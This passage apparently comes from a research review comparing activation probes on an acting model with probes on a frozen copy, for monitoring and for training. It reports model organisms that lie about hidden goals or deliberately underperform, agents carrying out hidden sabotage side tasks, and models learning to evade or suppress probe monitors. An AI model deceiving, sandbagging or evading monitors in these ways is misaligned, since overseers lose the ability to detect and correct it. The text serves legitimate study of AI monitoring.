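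These results suggest that an operator loses little by replaying the text to the same model in a slightly different format. They don't measure the loss from using a frozen copy, which sees the right context but has older weights. All the altered versions were still run through the acting model, so any disposition in its weights was available to every monitor.

### Sabotage and hidden goals

The most striking results for reading the acting model come from *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, half containing a statement the model should recognise as false because it contradicts something earlier in the conversation. Many of the transcripts end with a follow-up question, such as whether the assistant answered accurately. They fitted four kinds of probe, from simple linear ones to a small transformer that reads many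 tokens and six layers together.

They then tested the probes on agents that use tools to carry out an ordinary task and, in some episodes, also have instructions to complete a hidden side task. After each step, the operator appends a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The probe scores the activations once with the answer "No." filled in and once with "Yes.", and the difference is the step's score. Steps count as sabotage from the point where the agent starts the side task.

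At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a text monitor run on Kimi K3, another large model. The AUROCs were much closer. On SHADE-Arena, one of the two test environments, the strongest probe reached 98.7% and the strongest text monitor 97.7%. When Kimi K3 was the agent, however, a text monitor run on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol flagged more sabotage than any probe at the same 1% false positive rate, with the monitor's refusals to answer counted as alarms.

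The 25 to 28 points can't be credited to the choice of reader, because the monitors also differ in what they receive and how they were built. The agent has the instruction to sabotage in its context, and activations at every later token can carry information from it. The text monitor receives neither the agent's system prompt nor its reasoning. The probe was also trained on about 153,000 labelled transcripts, while Kimi K3 works from a written prompt, and only the probe benefits from the follow-up question. Isolating the effect of the reader would require training the same probe on another model or an earlier copy, giving that model the same tokens, including the system prompt, and comparing the results.

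The probes also did not read the activations the agent produced while acting. Qwen3.5's chat format deletes earlier reasoning once a new turn begins, so the model has to process the shortened transcript again before the probe can score the follow-up. The probe therefore reads activations from the acting model's weights, but not from its original context. Removing the reasoning does not seem to have hurt the probes. On the Nemotron-3 family, where the researchers could choose whether to keep the reasoning, keeping it lowered every probe's AUROC by 0.13 to 0.17 on the smallest model and made almost no difference on the largest. This may be because few of the training transcripts contained any reasoning.

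Another experiment in *Telling FIBS* is better evidence of private information. It uses model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. One organism recommends a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, to business customers and denies doing so. Its denial is a lie, but an organism without that goal can truthfully deny having it. The researchers removed the reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure, and a probe still separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. A reader with fixed weights could not have done this, for the reason given in the cloud-provider example above.

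The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight organisms, 81% and 83% on two that conceal a belief about the user's gender, and 63% on one that deliberately underperforms in mathematics. The 63% rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, so the model may not represent the goal until something brings it up. The Bird Labs organism behaves normally for customers on the free tier, and the probe caught only 2% of the cases where it denied the goal to them. No monitor can read private information that the model doesn't represent in the current context.

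Seven of these organisms come from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), earlier work at the UK's AI Security Institute that reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities had medians of 0.81 to 0.85 when ordinary models were prompted to lie. On the organisms, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A judge that read the organisms' reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that same reasoning to verify that the hidden beliefs existed. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how the code released by Goldowsky-Dill's team set the threshold for deception probes. Correcting it lowered recall at 1% false positives from at least 96% to 73.2%.

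Better training data and larger probes could explain much of the difference between the two studies, but their results are not directly comparable. Balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, drops when all of a detector's scores shift. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and the honest denials it had not flagged, which excludes the less clear cases.

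Their experiment included an even simpler detector, which asks the organism whether it told the truth and compares the probabilities it gives to the two answers, regardless of which one it would output. Its median AUROC across the eight organisms was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. The operator needed the acting model's weights to get information about the hidden goal, but output probabilities worked as well as activations.

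### Text the reader would not have written

A frozen copy or a different model also has the off-policy problem, because it reads text it did not generate. When a model writes a lie, its activations may reflect the choice to lie, whereas a model reading the same lie from another author only has to follow the text. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) raises this concern about lie detectors fitted on responses from people or other models. It instead has the model under study write both a truthful and a deceptive response to each prompt, and about 90% of the prompts yield a usable pair.

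Models seem to process their own text differently from text written by others. According to *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), models that have been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, carry an internal signal when someone else has written part of their turn. It is not yet known how they compute this signal, and they may just recognise their own style. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can detect such text, using 2,772 conversations, some of which contain an assistant turn from a different source. Claude Opus 4.6 did best when asked which turns were original, with an AUROC of 0.80. Most models never mentioned a replaced turn when asked only to continue the conversation, so the difference can be present internally without appearing in the output.

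A developer may fit a probe on off-policy text, which the acting model did not write, and then apply it to the acting model's own writing. *Telling FIBS* suggests that this can work. For most of the models tested, all the training transcripts were off-policy, yet the probes transferred to sabotage that the agents carried out themselves. Where the dataset did include a model's own writing, the researchers added off-policy examples of the same kind so that the probe could not succeed by detecting who wrote the text.

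The other case is a reader that processes off-policy text during monitoring, as a frozen copy does once training has changed the acting model's writing. The evidence here depends on the target. Invented citations are a property of the text, and the hallucination probes lost little when they read other models' writing. But a reader can represent the writer's intention only as far as the text reveals it. At the start of training, the frozen copy reads text that is effectively its own. Each update then makes the text a little less like what the copy would write, and a probe fitted only on the copy's own writing might start to respond to that difference. None of these experiments follows a copy through training to measure the effect. Fitting the probe on text from several models, as the hallucination and sabotage studies did, is a sensible precaution.

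### What a second reading costs

A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or about 16 billion operations per token for a model with 8 billion weights. A linear probe on an activation with 4,096 entries takes about 8,000 operations. If the acting model has already done its pass, the probe adds negligible computation.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared ways to catch prompts that try to extract instructions for biological weapons. Anthropic's existing approach used a separate language model as a filter, and running Claude 3.5 Haiku as the filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised serving costs by about 25%. The team compared separate classifiers of four sizes with methods that reuse the guarded model's computation. They trained all of them on about 70,000 synthetic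 prompts and used a score that emphasised performance at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

| Detector | Extra compute, as a share of the guarded model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.1% (illustrative) | Worse than the smallest separate classifier (0.6%) |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between the separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
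| Linear probe after an added question | 3% | Between the separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Guarded model's last layer, retrained | 4.25% (illustrative) | About level with the separate classifier costing 25% |

Anthropic keeps its models' architecture secret, so some of the compute figures are illustrative. Their ordering is still credible, since a probe or a single layer takes less compute than a whole model. Reading the acting model can require extra compute, because the model has to process the additional tokens in the added question or in the follow-up questions in *Telling FIBS*.

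In their Gemini report, Kramár and colleagues put the saving from using a probe instead of a language model as the monitor at more than 10,000-fold. Their selected probe, which detects requests for help with cyberattacks, had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite. The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The differences between monitors were larger on some kinds of attack. The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story, about twice as many as Flash. A plain linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts, while the selected probe missed 3%.

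Both teams compared probes with other kinds of classifier, but neither ran the same probe on a second copy of the guarded model, so the cost of doing that has to be estimated. Kramár and colleagues say that monitoring everything with a comparably capable language model could double the cost. A frozen copy could add a similar amount, because it processes every token that the acting model did. But the copy can stop at the layer that the probe reads. For the Llama probe at layer 31 of 80 described earlier, that cuts the extra computation to about 40% of a full pass. The copy also processes the whole response in parallel, which takes much less time than writing it. The second set of weights still takes up memory, unless training has changed the model only through a small add-on that the operator can switch off.

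A separate monitoring pass adds relatively less computation during reinforcement learning. Generating a response takes about one forward pass per token, and learning from it takes another forward pass plus a backward pass, which needs about as much arithmetic as two forward passes. One more forward pass to read the response therefore adds about a quarter to the total arithmetic. Many training set-ups already run the starting model over each response to penalise the policy for moving too far from it, and a probe can read the activations from that pass with almost no extra computation.

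Delay matters more for a deployed model. A probe on the acting model can score each token as the model writes it and stop a response partway. A separate reader lags by at least one forward pass, or by the whole response if the operator runs it only after the response is finished.

An operator can also run a small monitor on every input and a larger one only on the inputs the first flags. If the monitors use c₁ and c₂ compute per input, and the first passes on a fraction f of harmless inputs, the average compute per harmless input is c₁ + f × c₂. For example, suppose a probe uses 0.1% of the guarded model's compute and passes 5% of harmless inputs to a second model as large as the guarded one. Together they use 0.1 + 0.05 × 100, or 5.1% of the guarded model's compute. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute their best classifier needed more than tenfold this way, with little loss in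 detection. In the Gemini tests, passing 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of its cost.

The second stage in such a design could equally be a frozen copy with its own probe. But inputs that the first stage scores as harmless never reach the second, so, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, an attacker needs to fool only the weaker monitor. They had not tested any of their detectors against people deliberately trying to evade them. Training the acting model can cause the same problem without an attacker, because its probe can lose validity as the activations change, and the frozen copy would receive only the cases that the failing probe still flagged.

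## What training against the acting model's own activations does

Drift in the activations can by itself quickly disable a probe on the acting model. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes matched to a model that is still learning fall to near-chance performance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) from the new activations to the old ones restored the probes in all nine cases, so the information was still in the activations. Training with an attached score also pushes the activations in a particular direction, in addition to this drift.

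### How the score falls while the behaviour stays

A small example has activations with just two entries. The probe reads the first, so w = (1, 0) and b = 0, while the later layers use the second to determine what the model writes. Tokens of harmful answers sit at (2, 3) and tokens of harmless answers at (−2, 1), so they score 2 and −2. With the hinge loss max(0, 1 + s), each harmful token costs 3 and each harmless one costs nothing. Training then proceeds as follows:

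1. The policy writes a batch of answers, and the probe scores every token.
2. For each token that scores above −1, the loss pushes the activation along −w, which here means lowering the first entry.
3. Training cannot adjust an activation directly. It adjusts the weights of the layers up to the probe, and those layers process all text. Subtracting the same vector from every activation is enough to lower the loss, and it doesn't require the layers to treat harmful text differently. Subtracting (3, 0) moves harmful tokens to (−1, 3) and harmless ones to (−5, 1).
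4. Every token now scores −1 or lower, so the loss and its gradient are zero. The later layers still receive a 3 for harmful answers, and the model writes what it wrote before.

In a real model, the later layers probably make some use of the probe's direction, so a large shift along it could disrupt the text. But a penalty for changing the model's outputs on harmless prompts depends only on the next-token probabilities, so it doesn't discourage activation shifts that leave those probabilities unchanged.

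Refitting the probe removes this solution. A new probe fitted on the shifted activations could put its boundary at −3 on the first entry, halfway between the two groups. Harmful tokens would again score 2 and incur a loss of 3, and another shift would help only until the next refit. To lower the loss lastingly, the model has to change in some other way. It may write answers that the layer represents as harmless, which is what the developer wants. The layer may instead stop distinguishing harmful text from harmless text, so that a monitor reading it could not tell them apart. Or the model may come to represent its own answers differently from the labelled answers used for refitting. Finding out which of these happens requires an experiment.

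### Frozen and refitted probes compared

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes such an experiment. For harmfulness, the researchers used two models that comply with harmful requests, so that any safety measured later had to come from the probe. One was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no moderation mechanism. The other was an "abliterated" Llama 3 8B Instruct, in which a tool had removed the activation direction that produces refusals. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers.

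The harmfulness probes read layer 19 and were trained on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a labelled dataset, with every token given the label of its whole answer. The honesty probes read layers 20 to 35 and were trained on examples in which a model was told to lie or to be honest. The simplest detector was a single linear probe. The most elaborate, called a polytope, was a set of 16 probes on nonlinear features of the activation, and it flagged a token if any of the 16 did.

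In each harmfulness update, the policy answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts in up to 256 tokens each. The probe scored the tokens, and the gradient passed back through it into a small set of added weights. The full loss was

L = L_probe + β · KL(p₀ ‖ p)

where L_probe is the average hinge loss over the tokens, p₀ and p are the next-token probabilities of the original model and the policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p₀ log(p₀/p), which is zero when the two agree. The researchers computed this second term, the KL anchor, on answers to ordinary requests. Suppose the original model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 × log 1.5 + 0.1 × log 0.25, or about 0.23. With the β of 16 used for Mistral and Qwen, that costs about 3.6, slightly more than the 3 that a token scoring 2 costs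 under the hinge. The abliterated Llama had a looser anchor, with a β of 4.

The harmfulness runs lasted 50 updates and the honesty runs 30. The researchers either kept the probe frozen, continued fitting it after every update, or fitted a new one from scratch after every update. Both kinds of refitting used the current model's activations on the original labelled answers. Refitting therefore takes a fair amount of compute, because the changed model has to process the 1,500 labelled answers again after each update, while it writes only 16 new ones. A frozen copy would have to read only those 16.

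To measure harmfulness, the researchers used StrongREJECT, a grading method in which a judge model rates from 0 to 1 how much usable help an answer gives with a harmful request. They chose each run's checkpoint on one set of 100 prompts, requiring it to keep at least 95% of the original model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. They then tested it on 40 other prompts, with these results:

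| Detector and treatment during training | Mistral 7B | Abliterated Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Linear probe, continuously refitted | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Linear probe, new after each update | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, continuously refitted | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, new after each update | 0.05 | 0.22 |

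With frozen probes, the probe loss went to zero but the models remained harmful, as in the two-entry example. The polytope was no harder to satisfy than the single probe, so adding boundaries did not help while they stayed fixed. With refitting, harmfulness fell by at least 0.54 in every run. Neither way of refitting was consistently better, and with 40 prompts, the smaller differences in the table mean little.

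Training on the text alone did less well in most of these comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to prefer the better answer in each of many pairs. With 750 pairs, it brought Mistral to 0.15 and the abliterated Llama to 0.52. When both methods used the same pairs on Mistral, training against refitted probes did better with up to 1,000 pairs, and the two did about equally well with 5,000.

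### What the trained models write

After training against the refitted probes, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful prompts at the selected checkpoints. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" is an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Some answers looked like compliance but had placeholders where the harmful content would go. Others broke down into repeated sentences or runs of numbers, and such text made up a large share of Mistral's answers. The low harmfulness scores for these answers are accurate, but the loss only requires activations to leave the harmful side of a boundary and doesn't specify what a good answer would be. The trained models refused at most 6% of 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones.

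One argument for training on activations is that a model can learn to produce text that looks aligned without any deeper change, and that an objective defined on its internals is harder to satisfy superficially. The follow-up tests give mixed support for this. The refusal-removing tool changed harmfulness by between −0.03 and +0.07 in the models trained with continuously refitted probes, but raised it from 0.09 to 0.76 in the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct. However, the safety gained from the probes was easier to lose by accident than the safety gained from conventional training. Further training on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations raised harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83 in the Llama trained against 16 refitted probes, while the standard model stayed at about 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the later training overrode the small set of added weights.

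The honesty results look better. The MASK benchmark asks a model a question plainly to establish what it believes, then asks again under pressure to answer differently, and counts the model as honest if it doesn't contradict its stated belief. Before training, Qwen3-14B was honest on 47% of 100 such prompts. That rose to 63% with a refitted linear probe, 70% with the nonlinear polytope and 75% with a polytope of linear probes. The answers stayed coherent and on topic. For example, when asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model wrote one and invented whistleblowers to support it, while a trained version disputed the premise.

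These percentages are probably somewhat too high. The researchers chose the most honest checkpoint of each run using the same 100 prompts on which they report its honesty, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. Sampling error alone is about five percentage points, so the ranking of the three detectors is uncertain. The improvement over 47% is too large for these two problems to explain in the two polytope runs, and probably in the third. The comparison between frozen and refitted probes, however, relies on the harmfulness experiments.

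### Whether a fresh probe still reads the concept

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes from scratch on the selected checkpoints and tested them on held-out labelled answers. The figures are the AUROC at the best layer:

| Model and concept | Before training | After training against a refitted linear probe | After training against the refitted polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
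| Abliterated Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The layers' activations therefore still differed between harmful and harmless text, and between honest and dishonest text. The same was true after training against a frozen linear probe, where a fresh probe reached 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama. So a developer who noticed that the frozen probe had failed could have repaired the monitor by refitting it, although the model would still have been harmful.

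The main version of this test uses answers from a dataset, so it measures whether the trained model can still tell harmful text from harmless text when it processes someone else's writing. It doesn't show whether a monitor would catch the trained model's own remaining bad answers, which the model might represent differently. Accuracy also depends on the kind of dishonesty. On MASK, the pressure to lie comes from the situation rather than an explicit instruction. A fresh probe was already weak there before training, at 0.73, and training lowered that only slightly, to between 0.69 and 0.72.

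An operator who keeps the original probe doesn't benefit from what a fresh one could detect. When Fel and colleagues reran the method, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not they refitted the probe used in training. Refitting also may not recover the concept in every model. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) showed that developers can train models to suppress monitors that read the models' own activations, even when those monitors were not used in training. Monitors that read the original base models were unaffected.

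### Choosing preference pairs with a probe

A probe can also guide training without appearing in the loss. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried this with DPO on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training. The original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 abusive online comments. A linear probe scored the average activation of each response at layer 20, and the lowest- and highest-scoring responses became the preferred and rejected members of a pair. In a comparison run, a text classifier ranked the responses instead. The loss for each pair was

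−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the original model give them, and σ is the function that squashes a number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the policy makes the preferred response more likely, relative to the original model, and the rejected one less likely.

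Before training, 23% of the model's responses were toxic. The table shows the rate after training, the AUROC of probes not used in training, and the AUROC of new probes fitted on the trained model.

| Who chose the pairs | Toxic responses | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

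The classifier's lead in reducing toxicity is three or four responses out of 100, and the test favored it because the same classifier labeled the responses as toxic or not. The other two columns are more surprising, since the model remained easier to monitor after training on the probe's preferences than on the classifier's. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training favors keeping the features that the probe uses to separate the responses.

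That explanation is doubtful because the loss contains the probabilities of two responses and nothing from the probe or the classifier, which affect the model only by determining which response is preferred. If the difference in monitorability is real, it must come from the preference pairs. It may also be noise, since each condition had only one training run and the paper describes its results as noisy.

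The probe in this experiment also scored every response before training began, using the original model's activations, so the reward was in effect based on a frozen copy. The good AUROCs therefore don't show that a developer can safely train against activations that change as the model trains.

A second experiment did use the acting model's changing activations. Wehner and Fritz trained the model to imitate 10,000 toxic comments, added a frozen probe's output to the loss as a penalty, and backpropagated through the probe. This resembles the situation of a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered text without picking up its tone. Imitation alone raised the toxic share of responses from 22% to 38%, and adding the penalty lowered it only to 35%. The probes used in training had an AUROC of 0.942 with one probe and 0.958 with ten, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. Refitted probes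 had AUROCs of 0.973 and 0.957 respectively, compared with 0.958 without the penalty.

This damage is mild, which is consistent with the penalty having barely changed the behaviour. The paper attributes the damage to scores falling for all text while their order stayed much the same. If so, lowering the threshold would restore much of the accuracy. Toxicity is also easy to recognise from the text, so neither experiment tests the hidden behaviours that a developer would most want to detect by reading activations.

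### How much of the fall a frozen copy would share

Gupta and Jenner (2025), in *RL-Obfuscation*, measured how much of the drop in a monitor's detection came from changed text and how much from changed activations, using the two-reader comparison from the earlier worked example. They first took a version of Llama 2 7B without safety guardrails and trained it with reinforcement learning. A linear probe at layer 10, averaged over the tokens, initially detected the model's harmful answers. The reward favoured harmful answers that the probe did not flag, and no gradient flowed through the probe's score. After five passes through 1,000 harmful prompts, the model completely evaded the probe at a threshold that allowed 0.5% false positives.

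Three values of recall separate the causes. Let R₀ be the probe's recall on the original model as it writes its own answers. Let R₁ be its recall when the original model reads the trained model's answers, and R₂ its recall when the trained model reads those same answers. The words change between R₀ and R₁, and the weights change between R₁ and R₂. The share of the fall that comes from the text is

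(R₀ − R₁) / (R₀ − R₂)

and Gupta and Jenner put it at approximately 70%. The other 30% or so came from changes in how the model represented the same words. Gupta and Jenner's web page on the project describes a repeat of the measurement, in which a new probe fitted on the original model's activations for the trained model's answers gave a similar split.

R₁ is what a monitor on a frozen copy would have measured. If recall had started at 90% and fallen to zero, changed text would account for 63 points of that fall, and the frozen copy would also have missed those cases. It would still have caught the remaining 27%, in which the harmful content was still evident in the text and was hidden only by changes in the trained model's own activations. The acting model's monitor lost those 27 points even though the score was detached.

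The 70% figure comes from one model and one kind of probe, in a set-up meant as a stress test. Training directly rewarded harmful answers, whereas a developer who trains against a monitor normally wants the behaviour to stop and doesn't otherwise reward it. Other probes were also much harder to evade. The next table shows recall at 1% false positives after similar training against three kinds of probe on three models. Before training, every probe caught at least 96% of harmful answers.

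| Probe used in the reward | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 41% | 25% | 18% |
| Linear, highest token | 0% (answers useless) | 94% | 96% |
| Attention | 98% | 99% (answers useless) | 98% |

The policies lowered the average token score while still giving harmful answers, but they mostly failed to evade probes that respond to the single most suspicious token or learn which tokens to weigh. In the one run where a max-pooled linear probe caught nothing, the answers no longer contained any usable help, so there was no harmful behaviour to catch. Gupta and Jenner conclude that the training mainly exploited the way the monitor combined its token scores. Recall falls little with a sturdier probe, which leaves little drop to attribute to changes in either the text or the activations. However, the models had at most 14 billion parameters,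 and the largest was marginally better than the others at evading the averaged probe, so the sturdier probes may not hold up as well against larger models or longer training.

We also can't use the 70% figure to predict how well a frozen copy would work if it supplied the reward, because training could then change the reward only by changing the text the acting model writes.

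## Scoring the acting model's text with a frozen copy

Three methods published in 2026 compute part of a model's reward from a frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues use one to teach a model to correct its false claims, and Parekh and Goyal use one to make reasoning less padded. The third, from *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, trains a model to write practice problems. All three follow the same steps:

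1. Before training, the developer saves a copy of the model, runs labelled text through it, and fits a probe on its activations. The copy and the probe then stay fixed.
2. The policy writes a group of responses to a prompt.
3. The copy processes the prompt and each response by teacher forcing, and the probe turns the copy's activations into a score.
4. The score enters the reward as a plain number, alongside any other rewards, such as a mark for a correct answer.
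5. An update makes the better-rewarded responses in the group more likely. It changes only the policy's weights.

The methods differ mainly in step 4. Prasad and colleagues multiply the score by other grades. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* gives every invalid problem the same fixed penalty and every valid one its raw probe score. Parekh and Goyal use the score as a filter. Let r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the probe's average estimate that a reasoning step is padding. If p is below a threshold τ, the response keeps its reward r. Otherwise its reward becomes 0. The weight of each response in the update, called its advantage, is

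A = (filtered reward − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the filtered rewards in the group. The method also sets A to 0 for any response that the filter caught. Take a group of four responses with τ = 0.5:

| Response | Correct | p | Advantage without the filter | Advantage with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| B | Yes | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0 |
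| C | Yes | 0.2 | 0.58 | 1 |
| D | No | 0.3 | −1.73 | −1 |

The filter removes the padded response B's direct effect on the update, so the policy moves towards the concise answers A and C. Without the filter, training would reinforce all three equally. However, the filter never penalizes a response for padding. Even a response that is both wrong and padded gets an advantage of 0, instead of the negative advantage that D receives.

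A probe can do well on held-out examples and still make a poor reward if it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, because training relies on score differences within each group. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* therefore measures how much the reward varies across 512 of the model's own outputs before training starts. The coding and mathematics probes were about equally accurate, but the coding rewards varied more and the coding runs improved more.

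Running the frozen copy takes noticeable time. Parekh and Goyal measured about 319 milliseconds to score one long programming response with it, compared with 533 milliseconds for a forward and backward pass through the policy.

### Rewarding corrections of false claims

Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used a method they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR) to train Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the claims in the model's answers with web search and supplied the labels for four probes.

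Two of the probes form the monitor. One finds the checkable claims in the text, and the other estimates the probability that each claim is false. When that probability is high, the policy receives the claim in a separate context and writes a passage that maintains, retracts or corrects it. For example, after the model wrote that Babe Ruth had won twelve World Series titles, the trained policy added that he had won seven.

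The other two probes read the frozen copy during training and supply the reward, one for retractions and one for corrections. A retraction is easier to write than a correction because it only has to identify the doubtful claim and express uncertainty, so the researchers added a constraint that steers the mix towards 60% corrections and 40% retractions. Training lasted 360 steps. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, and the researchers estimate that grading the passages with Gemini would have cost $344,064.

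The headline result is a 58% fall in hallucinations, but most of it depends on running the probes after training as well. For every 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers:

- 10 disappear because the trained policy makes fewer false claims without any help.
- 35 disappear because the system inserts corrections and retractions into the answer as the policy writes it, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate.
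- 13 disappear, on balance, because an inserted passage corrects or retracts the claim itself.
- 42 remain.

An operator who deployed the trained policy without the probes would get only the first 10 points. Much of the remaining improvement doesn't need training. The original model, with the same monitor and inserted passages, achieved a reduction of about 31%. Prasad and colleagues attribute 24.9 points of that to more accurate later text, compared with 35 in the full system. Training therefore accounts for at most about 27 of the 58 points, and some of those come from sampling 32 versions of each passage from the policy and using the one the reward probes score highest. Answers with insertions also contain about 7% fewer claims, which leaves fewer opportunities for error.

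The 10-point improvement seems real. The trained policy made about as many claims per answer as the original, 63.4 compared with 63.6, so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed within about one point, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But Gemini produced both the labels for the probes and the final grades, using much the same prompts. If Gemini tends to mark a certain kind of false correction as correct, the probes could learn to reward it and the evaluation would count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues audited examples by hand to look for such errors.

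### Moving the probes to the trained policy

The monitor has to run while the policy is writing, so after training it reads the policy's own activations, although the researchers fitted it on the original model's. With passages inserted, 85% of its alarms were correct and it caught 56% of the hallucinations. Without insertions, the figures were 88% and 61%. These results are not comparable with the AUROC of 0.94 that the claim-classifying probe had on held-out data before training, because Gemini marked the claims in that test, whereas in use the monitor must find them itself. A missed hallucination may therefore be due to the locating probe rather than to drift in the activations.

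Prasad and colleagues thought the monitor would probably transfer to the trained policy, because the reward never included its scores. They were less sure about the reward probes, which training had optimised against, and tested these more directly. The policy wrote 32 passages for each flagged claim, and the reward probes picked the best one using activations from either the original model or the trained policy. The share of successful corrections and retractions, as graded by Gemini, was essentially the same in both cases.

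This test used a single training run. It also depends only on which passage ranks first, so it would miss a shift shared by all the scores, even if that shift disabled an alarm with a fixed threshold. The test can't show how well the probes would have worked if they had read the policy throughout training.

The results also do not support one of Goodfire's broader conclusions. In the company's account of the work, Prasad and colleagues write that changing behaviour turned out to be far easier than changing representations, but their set-up rewarded only changes in behaviour. The test does show that 360 steps of training on text did little incidental damage to these probes. The researchers call it "only a first data point".

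### Filtering out padded reasoning

Parekh and Goyal's method in *Drop the Act* and Goodfire's reward probes both read a frozen copy, although *Drop the Act* presents this as a difference. The methods differ in their target and in how they use the score. To find where padding begins, Parekh and Goyal cut the reasoning off after each step, tell the model to answer immediately, and check the result. If a ten-step solution first yields the correct answer after step 4, steps 5 to 10 count as padding. This labelling needs no human annotators, and it doesn't penalise a model for correcting an early mistake, because the correct answer appears only after the correction.

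They fitted a separate attention probe for each of four tasks, using activations from two layers of the original model. The probes' AUROCs on held-out data were between 0.92 and 0.99. The acting models were two small reasoning models. The one with 8 billion parameters was used for school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (LiveCodeBench), and the one with 7 billion for tool use and general knowledge (MMLU-Redux). Each comparison run used the same training without the filter. The table gives the final models' accuracy and the rate of padding according to the frozen probe.

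| Task and number of test cases | Padding, no filter | Padding, filter | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 500 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| Programming, 131 | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use, 68 | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| General knowledge, 500 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Parekh and Goyal summarise this as a reduction of 11 to 100%. The 100% reduction is from three padded solutions to none, and the general-knowledge reduction is from eight to four. The uncertainty ranges for tool use overlap. Only the programming reduction, from 35 padded responses to 10, is large enough to be convincing, but each condition had just one training run.

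In the paper's main results, programming accuracy rises from 30% to 37%, but those are the best figures reached at any point during training. The final model with the filter solved 24 problems, four fewer than the model without it. That gap could easily be due to chance, but there is also reason to expect some loss, because a filter against padding discards many correct responses. Among the unfiltered model's responses, the most padded third were correct about 33% of the time and the least padded third about 9%, since a model that never finds the answer can't continue past it.

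To test whether padding fell only because the filter favours short answers, Parekh and Goyal trained another model with a length penalty. Its programming responses were shorter than the filtered model's, but the padding rate rose to 37.4%.

### Checks that do not rely on the training probe

Parekh and Goyal also looked for padding that the training probe might have stopped recognising, mostly on the programming task.

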